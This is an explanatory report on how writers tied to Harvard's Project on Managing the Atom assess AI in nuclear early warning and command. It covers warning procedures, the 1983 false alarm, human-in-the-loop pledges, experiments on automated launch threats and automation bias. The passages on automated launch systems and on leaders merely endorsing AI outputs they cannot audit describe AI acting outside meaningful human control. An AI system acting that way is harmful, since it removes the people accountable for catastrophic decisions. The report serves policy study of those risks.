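# Harvard's Project on Managing the Atom on AI in Nuclear Command, Control and Early Warning

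## The project, its writers on AI, and how nuclear warning and command work

The Project on Managing the Atom is a nuclear policy research group in the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs at the Harvard Kennedy School. Its field is nuclear weapons, nuclear energy, non-proliferation and disarmament, according to the center's *Managing the Atom* page. A few people connected with it have written about artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is the people, procedures, sensors and links by which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send or withhold orders to nuclear forces. Early warning is the first stage of NC3, in which satellites, radars and analysts detect a possible missile attack and judge whether it is real.

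Matthew Bunn, a Harvard professor, has been the project's faculty lead since 2009. In *Managing the Atom*, he describes a group of roughly a dozen research fellows, a small staff and several faculty members, with "no single view on nuclear policies". The project therefore has no position on AI, though individuals in it do. Steven E. Miller, who directs the Belfer Center's International Security Program and edits the journal *International Security*, is co-principal investigator, according to his Center biography and *Steve Miller (USA)* (2025), a profile from Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament movement.

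The project's fellows come for ten months. The Belfer Center's *Managing the Atom Fellowship* lists stipends of $50,000 for pre-doctoral fellows and $60,000 for post-doctoral fellows, and requires each fellow to produce a substantial piece of work and present research at a public seminar. Fellows who study weapons often hold a joint fellowship with the International Security Program, so many biographies list both programs. The call for 2026–27 especially invites scholars working on rethinking nuclear deterrence and reducing its dangers, or on resolving regional proliferation crises. It does not mention AI, though an applicant could propose AI research under the deterrence topic.

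The Belfer Center's review of 2025 has the same emphasis. Its entry for the project covers a task force report, *Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy*, and a July trip to Shanghai and Beijing to explore strategic stability and nuclear risk reduction. The review covers AI under other Center programmes, one of which is developing AI tools for negotiation, diplomacy and crisis management.

### Who has written on AI and nuclear command

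*Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) is the most developed recent statement. It introduces a collection of articles on AI and the decision to go to war. Toni Erskine is at the Australian National University. Miller's affiliation in the article is the Belfer Center, with no mention of the project, but he held a post at the project when the article appeared. An earlier Belfer Center list of the project's people shows him in the same post. Erskine and Miller had already edited a collection on the same subject in 2024.

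Heather Williams has a longer record on AI and nuclear weapons, most of it from outside the project. In 2021 she and Jessica Cox published *The Unavoidable Technology*, on how AI could strengthen nuclear stability. The Belfer Center's *Heather Williams* page lists her at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2020–21, before her project fellowship. She then moved to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, though the Defense Science Board's *Heather Williams* (2023) biography still lists her as an associate fellow of the project. At CSIS she opened a public debate on reliance on AI in NC3, recorded in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025).

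*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) is also linked to the project, but it concerns the spread of nuclear weapons rather than their command. It models a race between technologies that help a state hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others detect it, and measures which side is ahead by subtracting a detection score from a concealment score. Detection starts 30 points ahead, but could lose that lead if AI makes concealment improve along a steep growth curve while detection improves only in occasional jumps, usually after a crisis. Stephen Herzog lists the project among his affiliations. David Allison lists Yale and has a separate article on integrating AI with nuclear weapons.

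| Person | Tie to the project at the time | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven E. Miller, with Toni Erskine | Co-principal investigator | Edited collection, 2024 | AI in states' decisions to go to war |
| Steven E. Miller, with Toni Erskine | Co-principal investigator | *Computer says, "war"*, January 2026 | The same, with nuclear weapons as one of four recent developments |
| Heather Williams, with Jessica Cox | None yet; fellow at MIT | *The Unavoidable Technology*, 2021 | How AI could strengthen nuclear stability |
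| Heather Williams | Associate, by her 2023 biography; employed at CSIS | Introduction to a public debate, January 2025 | Reliance on AI in NC3 |
| David Allison | None listed; Yale | Article on integrating AI with nuclear weapons, forthcoming in 2025 | AI and nuclear weapons |
| Stephen Herzog, with David Allison | Listed affiliation | *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, 2025 | Hiding and detecting weapons programmes; not NC3 |

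Miller is the only author here who wrote about AI and nuclear command while holding a documented project post, if the proliferation article and the debate are excluded. He did so twice, both times with a co-author from outside Harvard. Even his subject, decisions to go to war, is broader than NC3, because most of those decisions are not nuclear.

A larger group of writers has looser ties to the project. Benjamin Zala and Ariel Levite have written on AI and crisis stability. Tong Zhao, a former Belfer Center fellow now at the Carnegie Endowment, sat on a July 2026 panel on AI in nuclear weapon systems (Kimball 2026, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*). In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, another former fellow, compares the US president's sole authority over nuclear launch with the power that heads of AI companies have to release their models. The comparison concerns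 how to govern AI and doesn't cover what AI might do inside a warning centre.

### A missile warning, step by step

The United States has the best-documented nuclear command and warning system. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, cite an estimate that it includes more than 200 separate ground, space and airborne systems, many of which also serve conventional forces. All of them must meet two requirements that officials call "always/never". The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and must never work otherwise.

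The first sign of a ballistic missile attack would most likely come from the Space-Based Infrared System, the current constellation of satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust, according to Hays (2026) in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. A report from those satellites alone might be enough to wake the president.

Acting on a warning is supposed to require evidence from at least two independent kinds of sensor, a rule specialists call dual phenomenology. The second kind is usually ground radar. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain cover the polar routes that missiles from Russia would take, and others in Massachusetts and California watch for missiles launched from submarines. Coverage to the south is weaker because the Air Force closed its southern-facing radars in Texas and Georgia. That gap has mattered more since China's 2021 tests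 of a glide vehicle that travels part of the way in orbit and could approach from the south, where there may be no second sensor to confirm a warning.

In the next stage, assessment, computers merge the sensor feeds, work out each missile's trajectory, predicted point of impact and time to target, and raise an alert when the data cross preset thresholds. Officers at the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and at other command posts check the result against further sources, then hold a scripted series of secure calls. They assess the threat in an early conference, bring in the president and senior commanders for a missile attack conference if the evidence still points to an attack, and oversee the sending of orders in a last one. This process stopped a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape put a simulated Soviet attack onto the displays at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian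 air defence command. Officers convened the first conference but never went on to the second.

If the president decides to respond, a military aide supplies the "football", a briefcase with war plans and communications equipment. The president confirms his or her identity with codes from a card and picks an option. The president can launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land, or wait until the first detonations or until the whole attack is over. The US government is deliberately vague about which it prefers.

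The pressure to launch early comes mainly from missiles in fixed silos, which an enemy could destroy on the ground. Submarines at sea are far harder to find and give the United States its most secure second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. When both sides can count on that ability, neither has reason to strike first in a crisis for fear of being struck, a condition strategists call crisis stability.

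The order goes out as a short encrypted message over several routes at once, including very-low-frequency radio, which penetrates seawater. Crews authenticate it, and no one can carry it out alone. Bombers can turn back, but a land-based missile can't be recalled after launch.

Hays puts the warning time for the whole sequence at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack, and at only minutes for some submarine-launched or hypersonic weapons. Published times for the separate steps are estimates. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading scholar of command systems, estimated that warning crews have about three minutes to judge the first sensor data. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to decide. Blair estimated that missiles would leave their silos about five minutes after a president's decision, and that submarines would launch theirs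 after about fifteen.

| Step | Rough time | Automated now | Where analysts propose or expect AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite detection | About a minute after launch | Signal processing; alerts at preset thresholds | Pattern recognition to tell launches from normal activity |
| Radar confirmation | Several minutes later, once the missile rises above the radar's horizon | Detection and tracking | Combining many radars and satellites; telling warheads from decoys |
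| Assessment | About 3 minutes from first data | Trajectory, impact and time-to-target calculations | Faster confirmation; fewer false alarms |
| Conference and decision | About 6 minutes | Software that displays options and their consequences | Recommended courses of action; new strike options drawn up during the crisis |
| Order and launch | About 5 minutes for silos, 15 for submarines | Composing the coded message after a human decision | Routing messages through jammed or damaged networks |

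One minute for detection, three for assessment, six for the decision and five for a silo launch add up to fifteen minutes. That leaves fifteen minutes to spare if the missiles take half an hour to arrive, but none at the lower end of Hays's range. In that case, any wait for radar has to come out of the time allotted to one of these steps.

Much of the case for AI rests on this arithmetic. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences with more participants. Hays also notes that some experts fear automated decision aids at this stage would raise the risk of miscalculation. War on the Rocks' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024) argues that AI could reduce nuclear risk by improving warning and making second-strike forces more resilient.

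All the automation in the table's third column leaves the launch decision to people. Some of it is decision support, software that gives decision makers analysis, predictions or recommendations but does not act itself. The rest carries out decisions people have already made. Specialists say there is a human in the loop when no action happens unless a person initiates it, and a human on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.

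Outsiders cannot easily tell how many of the proposals in the fourth column have been put into practice, because much of the system is secret. Saltini and colleagues think it highly likely that integration of advanced AI has begun. Their evidence is indirect and includes statements by the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, that AI will be central to modernising NC3. It also includes agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic work with US nuclear weapons laboratories, but these concern research and the evaluation of nuclear risks, so they do not show that warning centres rely on language models.

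Hays also raises certification as a practical obstacle. The present warning satellites have gone through a strict certification process for nuclear use, but the larger and cheaper constellations now joining them have not. Nobody has settled how much weight to give the new constellations' data, or how to certify an AI tool that combines data from both.

### The false alarm of September 1983

The best-known failure of a warning system happened in the Soviet Union. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was duty officer at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the country's new warning satellites. A siren went off, and the display showed a missile launch from a base in the United States. The computer rated the report as highly reliable. Within minutes it showed four more launches. Relations with Washington were already at their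 worst in years, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

Petrov could not launch anything. His job was to assess the alarm and report to his superiors, and he told them it was false. In later interviews he gave several reasons. He expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, and the alarm showed only five. The satellite system was new and he did not trust it. Operators watching the satellites' optical images could see no missile. Ground radars had detected nothing either, but this was weak evidence because he had to report before missiles from America would have had time to rise above the radars' horizon. He later said he had put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

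No missiles came. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellites had registered as rocket exhaust. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for leaving gaps in the duty log, and the story became public only in the 1990s.

Petrov may not have prevented a nuclear war, though people often say he did. If he had reported a real attack, the decision would have passed to commanders who could still have waited for radar. A strict two-sensor rule would have caught the same error, though several minutes later. Petrov added speed and an idea of how an enemy would start a nuclear war, which was not in the sensor data. He also resisted automation bias, the human tendency to accept a computer's output even when other evidence contradicts it. But his main argument was a guess about American strategy. If an enemy had opened with a handful of missiles aimed at the Soviet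 leadership, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack.

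## Keeping a human in the loop

Erskine and Miller's January 2026 article describes three ways AI could affect a decision to use nuclear weapons. A state could hand the decision over to AI. It could leave the decision with people but let AI supply much of the information they rely on. Or AI could affect crisis stability by altering the balance between nuclear forces, for example by making submarines easier to find, which would change what leaders think they stand to gain or lose. The first two depend on what role people keep in the decision.

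Erskine and Miller made an earlier version of the argument, covering wars of every kind, in *AI and the Decision to Go to War* (2024), an article in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs*. They predicted that AI would soon and inevitably play a more direct part in decisions to start wars, either by acting automatically in self-defence or by advising the people who decide. They reasoned that AI was already spreading through other kinds of decision, such as medical diagnosis, and that states would feel they had to match their rivals. The comparison with medicine is loose, because a hospital can check a system's predictions against thousands of past patients and no government has a comparable record of nuclear crises. The pressure to match rivals is a better reason, since it doesn't depend on whether the systems work.

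### Handing over the decision

The present US launch procedure has a human in the loop, because no strike begins until the president picks an option. A human would be on the loop if a launch system fired on a warning from its own sensors unless an officer cancelled the launch. With a human out of the loop, the system runs without human intervention once someone has set it up. The standard fictional example is the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which explodes automatically after a nuclear attack and which nobody can switch off.

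The nearest real system, the Soviet Union's Dead Hand (also called Perimeter), is harder to classify. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how it worked. Once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for a working communications link to the leadership, and if there was none, it passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. A human was still in the loop, but an automatic process had given this official the authority to launch and much of the evidence for doing so.

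Erskine and Miller think the idea of full automation has "died a rapid death", although it could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain. It still has a few defenders, including Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who argued in 2019 that new weapons leave so little warning time that the United States may need an automated response system of its own.

Schwartz and Horowitz, two American political scientists, studied a more aggressive use of automation. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. A computer does not take that risk into account unless someone programs it to. Automating the launch can therefore make the threat easier to believe, because the leader gives up the ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out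 of the car.

They tested the idea on people in Britain, a country that such a threat might target. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. They estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO ignored the warning, and said whether they would support NATO doing so. Then they answered again after reading that Putin had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries. In one version Putin kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. Members of the public read one version, and Members of Parliament read both.

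| Effect of automating the explicit threat | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Threat more believable? | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes | No significant difference |
| Less support for crossing the line? | Yes | No significant difference | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Accidental launch seems likelier? | Yes, by about 13 points | Yes | No significant difference |

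In the first study, 20% of those who read the automated version strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of those who read the other version. That study's text explicitly stated that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped this sentence from the later studies because a real system might have an override.

The MPs' answers matter most for policy and are the hardest to interpret. On average, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at about 39% whether or not the launch was automatic, but automation made them less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimate when they could not reason with the other side's computer, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The researchers did not test either explanation.

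The design also gave automation its best chance of having an effect, because respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, accept that a real government would struggle to prove this, since it would be unlikely to share its source code and would have an incentive to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest".

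They also think most leaders are unlikely to automate launch, partly because of the risk of malfunction, and note that politicians are often reluctant to give up personal control. People who consider the danger overstated make the same argument, which is persuasive for launch decisions. The most likely exceptions are states that fear an enemy will kill their leaders first, or that are losing a conventional war. But a leader who takes advice from AI keeps formal control, so a reluctance to share power doesn't guard against reliance on that advice.

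### What governments have promised

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. The main texts are these:

| Date | Who | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | France, the United Kingdom and the United States, in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
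| 2022, repeated in 2024 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review and then its employment guidance | A human "in the loop" for every step "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use |
| September 2024 | 61 states that supported the Blueprint for Action from a summit in Seoul on military AI | "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in the same kinds of action |
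| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi, meeting in Lima | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |

The first three texts cover actions critical to "informing" a decision, which on a natural reading includes early warning and intelligence. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision itself, so their statement would still hold if software did all the work of a warning centre and a president then gave the order. Even the broader texts do not specify how much human involvement is enough.

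Another weakness is that the 2022 three-country paper never mentions AI, as John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). A draft of a US-led declaration on military AI contained the same promise, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

Coverage is also incomplete. Schwartz and Horowitz list four of the nine nuclear-armed states (China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States) as having made commitments of this kind. Russia is not among them. Saltini and Pan (2024) write in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* that there is no simple way to verify such commitments. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* calls them meaningful first steps that do not fully address the risks.

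It is unclear how firmly the American promises still held in late 2026. They all date from the Biden administration, and a later president can change policy. In March 2025, under President Trump, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". That September, Shanahan wrote that it remained to be seen whether later administrations would follow through on the agreement with Xi. In August 2026 Schwartz and Horowitz still described Washington and Beijing as having informally agreed not to automate nuclear decisions. Their description is some evidence that the understanding had survived, but not that either government had renewed it.

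### The person in the loop

Erskine and Miller accept that a human in the loop is the only sensible policy. They worry that a leader could make the decision personally while relying on AI for most of their understanding of the situation. They ask which human is in the loop, whether that person can understand and control it, and whether there will be only one loop.

They write only briefly about which human should be in the loop, noting that the choice obviously matters "in the era of Putin and Trump". It mattered before AI as well, since American presidents already had sole authority to order a launch. AI could change how many people examine a warning before it reaches the president. Officers well below the head of state stopped the false alarms of 1979 and 1983, and a promise that a human will make the final decision does nothing to keep such officers in their posts.

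The sociologist Jenny Davis wants "experts in the loop", meaning that senior officers and intelligence specialists should be core decision makers. They would get basic training in AI, and their own expertise would be regularly assessed. Davis considers technicians inadequate for the role because they know the software better than the subject. Her proposal is among the policy recommendations of the research group that Erskine leads, whose workshops Erskine and Miller convened. Erskine (2025) compiled the recommendations in *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* for Australia's defence department, which had funded the work. The proposal suits the assessment of a warning and the conference calls that follow. It has less force at the last step, because an American president need not be an expert or take an expert's advice.

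It is harder to say whether the person in the loop can understand the system. Erskine and Miller cite Leins and Kaspersen, who wrote in 2021 that no single human can understand and oversee complex AI systems. This is probably true, but requiring leaders to have that understanding sets too high a standard. No president has had to understand the software that turns radar returns into a predicted point of impact, and presidents rely on other people to have tested it. A leader does need to know how often a system is wrong, under what conditions, and what evidence its current output is based on. Erskine's own recommendation is closer to this, since she wants political and military leaders to learn that the outputs of decision-support systems are statistical inferences, or "data-driven guesses".

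Training of that kind helps only if leaders know that AI was involved, and Shanahan thinks they may not. He is concerned about the many systems outside NC3 that feed information into it. For example, an image-recognition program built for conventional targeting might flag unusual activity at a missile base, and an analyst might use a language model to summarise the reports. When the conclusions reached a nuclear briefing, perhaps nobody there would know how much of them came from software. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and Shanahan says a staggering number of outside systems connect to them or could.

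Shanahan saw no evidence in 2025 that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into NC3, though he thought its use in neighbouring systems was almost certain. Saltini and colleagues judged that year that direct integration had very likely begun. The disagreement matters little to his argument, because a rule that applied only inside NC3 would miss the indirect influence of AI in neighbouring systems. He proposes requiring officials to declare any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options, and having analysts map how AI in conventional systems could influence a nuclear decision.

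Erskine and Miller fear that speed, complexity and automation bias will leave leaders merely endorsing outputs they can neither understand nor audit. A person who can only accept or refuse still has considerable power, since no American nuclear weapon launches by default, but they need grounds to refuse. An officer who doubts a satellite alarm can wait to see whether radar confirms it. If one AI system has already merged the satellite and radar data into a single assessment, the officer has no separate evidence to check it against.

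Neil Renic, another member of the group, suggests using virtual reality exercises to find out where human control fails. He would put decision makers under increasing time pressure and record when they can no longer reason about a recommendation or override it. A government could then test human control before buying a system. Such exercises cannot reproduce the fear of a real attack, so a good result would be weaker evidence than a bad one.

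Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes see more promise in AI advice than their colleagues do. In thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and on Able Archer, the 1983 NATO exercise that alarmed Moscow, they argue that AI could help leaders recognise that an opponent is acting from fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. They still want people to decide, and they warn that heavy reliance on data could crowd out the face-to-face contact that builds trust. Their argument fits a crisis that lasts for days, like Cuba's, much better than a missile warning. It also requires the system to have reliable evidence of what the opponent fears, the information governments most often lack in a crisis.

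### When agencies' systems disagree

Erskine and Miller's most original question is whether there will be a single loop. The 18 organisations in the US intelligence community have a combined annual budget of more than $100 billion and often treat one another as rivals. If each builds its own AI tools, a president could receive conflicting assessments, or a compromise that hides the conflict.

Suppose that on the fourth day of a crisis the president asks whether an adversary is preparing a nuclear strike. One agency's system analyses satellite images of mobile missile launchers leaving their bases and estimates the probability at 70%. A second agency's system, working from intercepted communications, classifies the movement as a routine precaution and estimates 20%. A third agency uses a language model to analyse all available reporting and gets 75%.

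An official with little time averages the three estimates and tells the president that a strike is more likely than not, at 55%. But the reporting fed into the third system included the first agency's alert, so the same launchers were counted twice. Without the third estimate, the average is 45%. The president has been in the loop throughout, yet may be about to put nuclear forces on alert because nobody in the room has noticed the double count.

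If the president had seen the 70 and the 20 separately, the obvious next step would have been to ask why they differed. Disagreement between systems can therefore be a safeguard, like the rule requiring two kinds of sensor, if the systems draw on different evidence and someone reports the conflict. But it also lets a leader who already favours one course choose the assessment that supports it.

The problem is more likely in a slow crisis than in a missile attack, because warning of an attack passes through one established series of conferences. It is also still a prediction, since Erskine and Miller's evidence is about rivalry between agencies, and they offer no case in which AI systems gave a leader conflicting advice on nuclear weapons.

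### From promises to safeguards

The group's other nuclear recommendations concern what should support a promise of human control. Erskine also submitted a shorter version of the document, with the same nuclear advice, to the UN Secretary-General, who was collecting views on military AI at the General Assembly's request.

Benjamin Zala's proposals are the most specific. He would limit what officials may use AI-assisted warning data for, giving priority to tasks such as working out how to evade an incoming attack or verifying arms control agreements. He wants risk assessments to cover early warning and advanced conventional weapons as well as launch orders, and to include allies without nuclear weapons. He also favours informal talks between nuclear-armed states to agree on red lines. A limit on use is easier to write down than a standard of understanding, but it would be hard to keep in a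 crisis because nobody is likely to ignore an alarm just because AI helped raise it.

Luba Zatsepina recommends regular risk assessments, exchanges of data between nuclear-armed states and "human-in-the-loop safeguards", which she describes as making sure that human operators always oversee the AI. Erskine and Miller define a human who oversees a system that acts by itself as on the loop rather than in it. Specialists in one research group use the term this loosely, so governments can easily sign the same statement and mean different things by it.

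Saltini and Pan, who work on non-proliferation, would rather judge a command system by its results. They want nuclear-armed states to agree on a maximum probability of accidental launch, such as one in 10 million per year. Their model is civil nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a benchmark in 1986 of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation and left operators some freedom in how to meet such goals.

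To estimate the risk, engineers would draw an event tree, a diagram that starts with a fault and branches at each safeguard that might stop it. In a hypothetical example, an AI warning tool reports a non-existent attack once in ten years, other systems fail to correct one such report in 1,000, and operators fail to catch one in 100 of those that remain. If every uncaught report led to a launch, the annual probability of a launch would be 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in a million, which is ten times the proposed ceiling. If operators trusted the tool so much that they failed to catch half of the remaining reports, human review would add little protection and the probability would rise to one in 20,000.

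These figures are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get. Saltini and Pan acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to human and organisational failures, which are central here. Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, far too short a time to check a claim of one in 10 million. Saltini and Pan reply that states that tried to quantify the risk and found it impossible, or found the risk unacceptably high, would at least learn that promises of human control are not enough. The calculation is more convincing as a way to compare two designs for a warning system than as a limit that rival states could enforce on each other.

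Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (November 2026) proposes cooperative security agreements to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Verification would be a problem for any such agreement. Schwartz and Horowitz support a treaty against automated launch but expect compliance to be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to verify, so they also want each state to write the ban into its own law. Limits on AI advice would be even harder to check, because inspectors would need to know how officials use software in some of a government's most secret rooms.

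## Automation bias and decision time in early warning

Two pairs of writers with ties to the project emphasise opposite effects of AI on nuclear danger. Cox and Williams argue in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, while Erskine and Miller emphasise the risk that people will defer to machines that work too fast for anyone to check. Williams had no tie to the project when her article with Cox came out. Cox had earlier written, as NATO's director of nuclear policy, in *Old and new challenges show the need to bolster NATO's nuclear deterrent* that keeping ahead of emerging technologies would be a constant process.

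AI could make nuclear forces safer most directly by improving early warning. Software that told missile launches from harmless heat sources more reliably would let fewer false alarms reach a president and miss fewer real attacks. Messmer (2025) argues in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation, but only if governments understand the risks better.

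Optimists are in a minority. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) used a chatbot to search for work on the subject since 2022 and got several hundred results. Lin set aside arms control and anything by or about the US military, and judged the prevailing view in the rest to be negative, mostly because of fears about stability and accidental escalation. A single chatbot search is a rough measure of opinion, and the majority could be wrong.

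Erskine and Miller's worry applies even if the software is accurate. A tool can make fewer mistakes while its users become less careful, and the net effect depends on which change is larger.

### How often an alarm is real

A worked example shows why. All its figures are illustrative. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is one in a million, that the warning system detects 99% of attacks, and that it raises one false alarm every 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over a million days it would raise 100 false alarms and, on average, detect about one attack. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore about 1%:

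0.99 × 0.000001 ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 0.01

In a severe crisis the chance of attack might rise to one in 1,000 per day. The same alarm from the same sensors would then be real about 91% of the time. Most of what an officer needs to interpret the alarm comes from the political situation, and the sensors can't supply it. The 91% figure also assumes that false alarms are no more common in a crisis. If unusual military activity made them ten times as common, the figure would fall to about 50%, roughly the odds Petrov later said he had given his own alarm.

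Suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold, and that its record makes operators much more willing to accept its alarms. Accepting an alarm here means reporting it up the chain as a real attack, not launching anything.

| Illustrative figures | Present system | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per million days | 100 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm is real on an ordinary day | 1% | 9% |
| Chance that an alarm is real in a crisis | 91% | 99% |
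| Share of false alarms that operators accept | 5% | 60% |
| False alarms accepted per million days | 5 | 6 |

In this example, the software produces a tenth as many false alarms, but operators accept slightly more false alarms in total than before. Greater accuracy reduces the number of accepted false alarms only if the acceptance rate rises by a smaller factor than the number of false alarms falls. Here the break-even acceptance rate is 50%.

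Some extra deference would be justified, because 99% of the new system's alarms in a crisis would be real. On an ordinary day, however, more than nine in ten would still be false, so the right amount of trust depends on the political situation. Operators would also have very little experience to learn from, because a system that raises a false alarm every 270 years would probably never do so during their careers.

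### What accidents and experiments show

Nobody has published a test of how nuclear warning crews respond to AI, so the evidence comes from related fields. The closest real cases are in air defence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American systems that track incoming aircraft and missiles and can fire without human input.

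The Army's Patriot system was involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them it misclassified allied aircraft, and three people died. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, partly because a ballistic missile leaves operators so little time. Training relied on rote drills, and success in the 1991 Gulf War had given crews confidence in the system. But in some of the 2003 incidents Patriot was in a semi-automatic mode, and the human in the loop confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified target.

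The Navy took the opposite approach with its similar Aegis system, teaching crews to expect equipment faults and rely on their own judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. They were fighting Iranian ships and had intelligence suggesting an attack that weekend. Researchers call this rejection of sound automated advice "algorithm aversion". More accurate software would not have prevented the accident, because the crew disregarded accurate information. A warning crew that expected a nuclear attack could make the same mistake.

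Two accidents are too few to show how often crews make mistakes, and both systems followed fixed rules rather than using machine learning. A single crew could also open fire on its own, whereas a missile warning passes through several conferences. Still, the cases involve trained operators in a real war, which no survey can reproduce.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, identified aircraft. Respondents made a first identification, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew most. The difficulty of the task and how competent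 the adviser was said to be also affected the answers.

This pattern suggests that a quick fix, such as a one-hour briefing on AI, could turn a sceptical official into an overconfident one. But identifying an aircraft in an online survey is very different from judging a missile attack, and the respondents knew that nothing would happen if they were wrong.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They found the cadets less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They suggest military education may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. Timing is another possible explanation, because the public had taken the survey by mid-2023 and the cadets had about two more years to get used to AI. The cadets were also students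 with no experience of running a warning centre, and took part for a small amount of course credit.

The same paper cites a research review reporting that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when their software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. This supports the direction of the change in the worked example, but not its size. It also means that a tool's reliability could make its rare failures harder to catch.

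The evidence from serving officers concerns their trust in AI rather than their mistakes with it. *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026) reports an experiment that Lushenko ran in October 2023 with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. In this conjoint experiment, the officers judged hypothetical systems with varying features, so that Lushenko could estimate how much each feature mattered. Their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on a combination of technical features, how the military would use the system, and oversight. In *Trust but Verify*, a Modern War Institute account of survey research on service members, Lushenko reports that trust rises when a system is non-lethal, works under human supervision and has a low rate of false positives.

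An AI tool for early warning could have all three features. It would analyse data rather than fire weapons, a person would supervise it, and its makers would advertise its low rate of false alarms. Officers might therefore trust it more than most other military AI. The survey can't show whether they would trust it too much, because that depends on how accurate the tool was and whether they would notice its errors.

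### Training crews to disagree

Yee-Kuang Heng, a contributor to Erskine and Miller's collection, suggests that institutions could prepare for automation bias and loss of skill mainly through better education about AI and an organisational duty to challenge its recommendations. Role-playing exercises could put officials in a crisis where the software is wrong. A designated challenger could argue against the software's output before the group settles on a view. This would also help against groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts.

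The experiments suggest that such training needs to be thorough. The tool would almost never fail in real service, so crews would have to see it fail in exercises often enough to remember that it can. Those exercises would have to be kept well away from the operational displays, where data from a training tape appeared in 1979.

Practice also matters because skills fade. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which ice caused inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off and the crew stalled the aircraft. Automation had made flying much safer but had also given pilots fewer chances to handle an aircraft in difficulty. An officer who had spent years approving a machine's assessments might likewise struggle to read raw sensor data when the machine failed.

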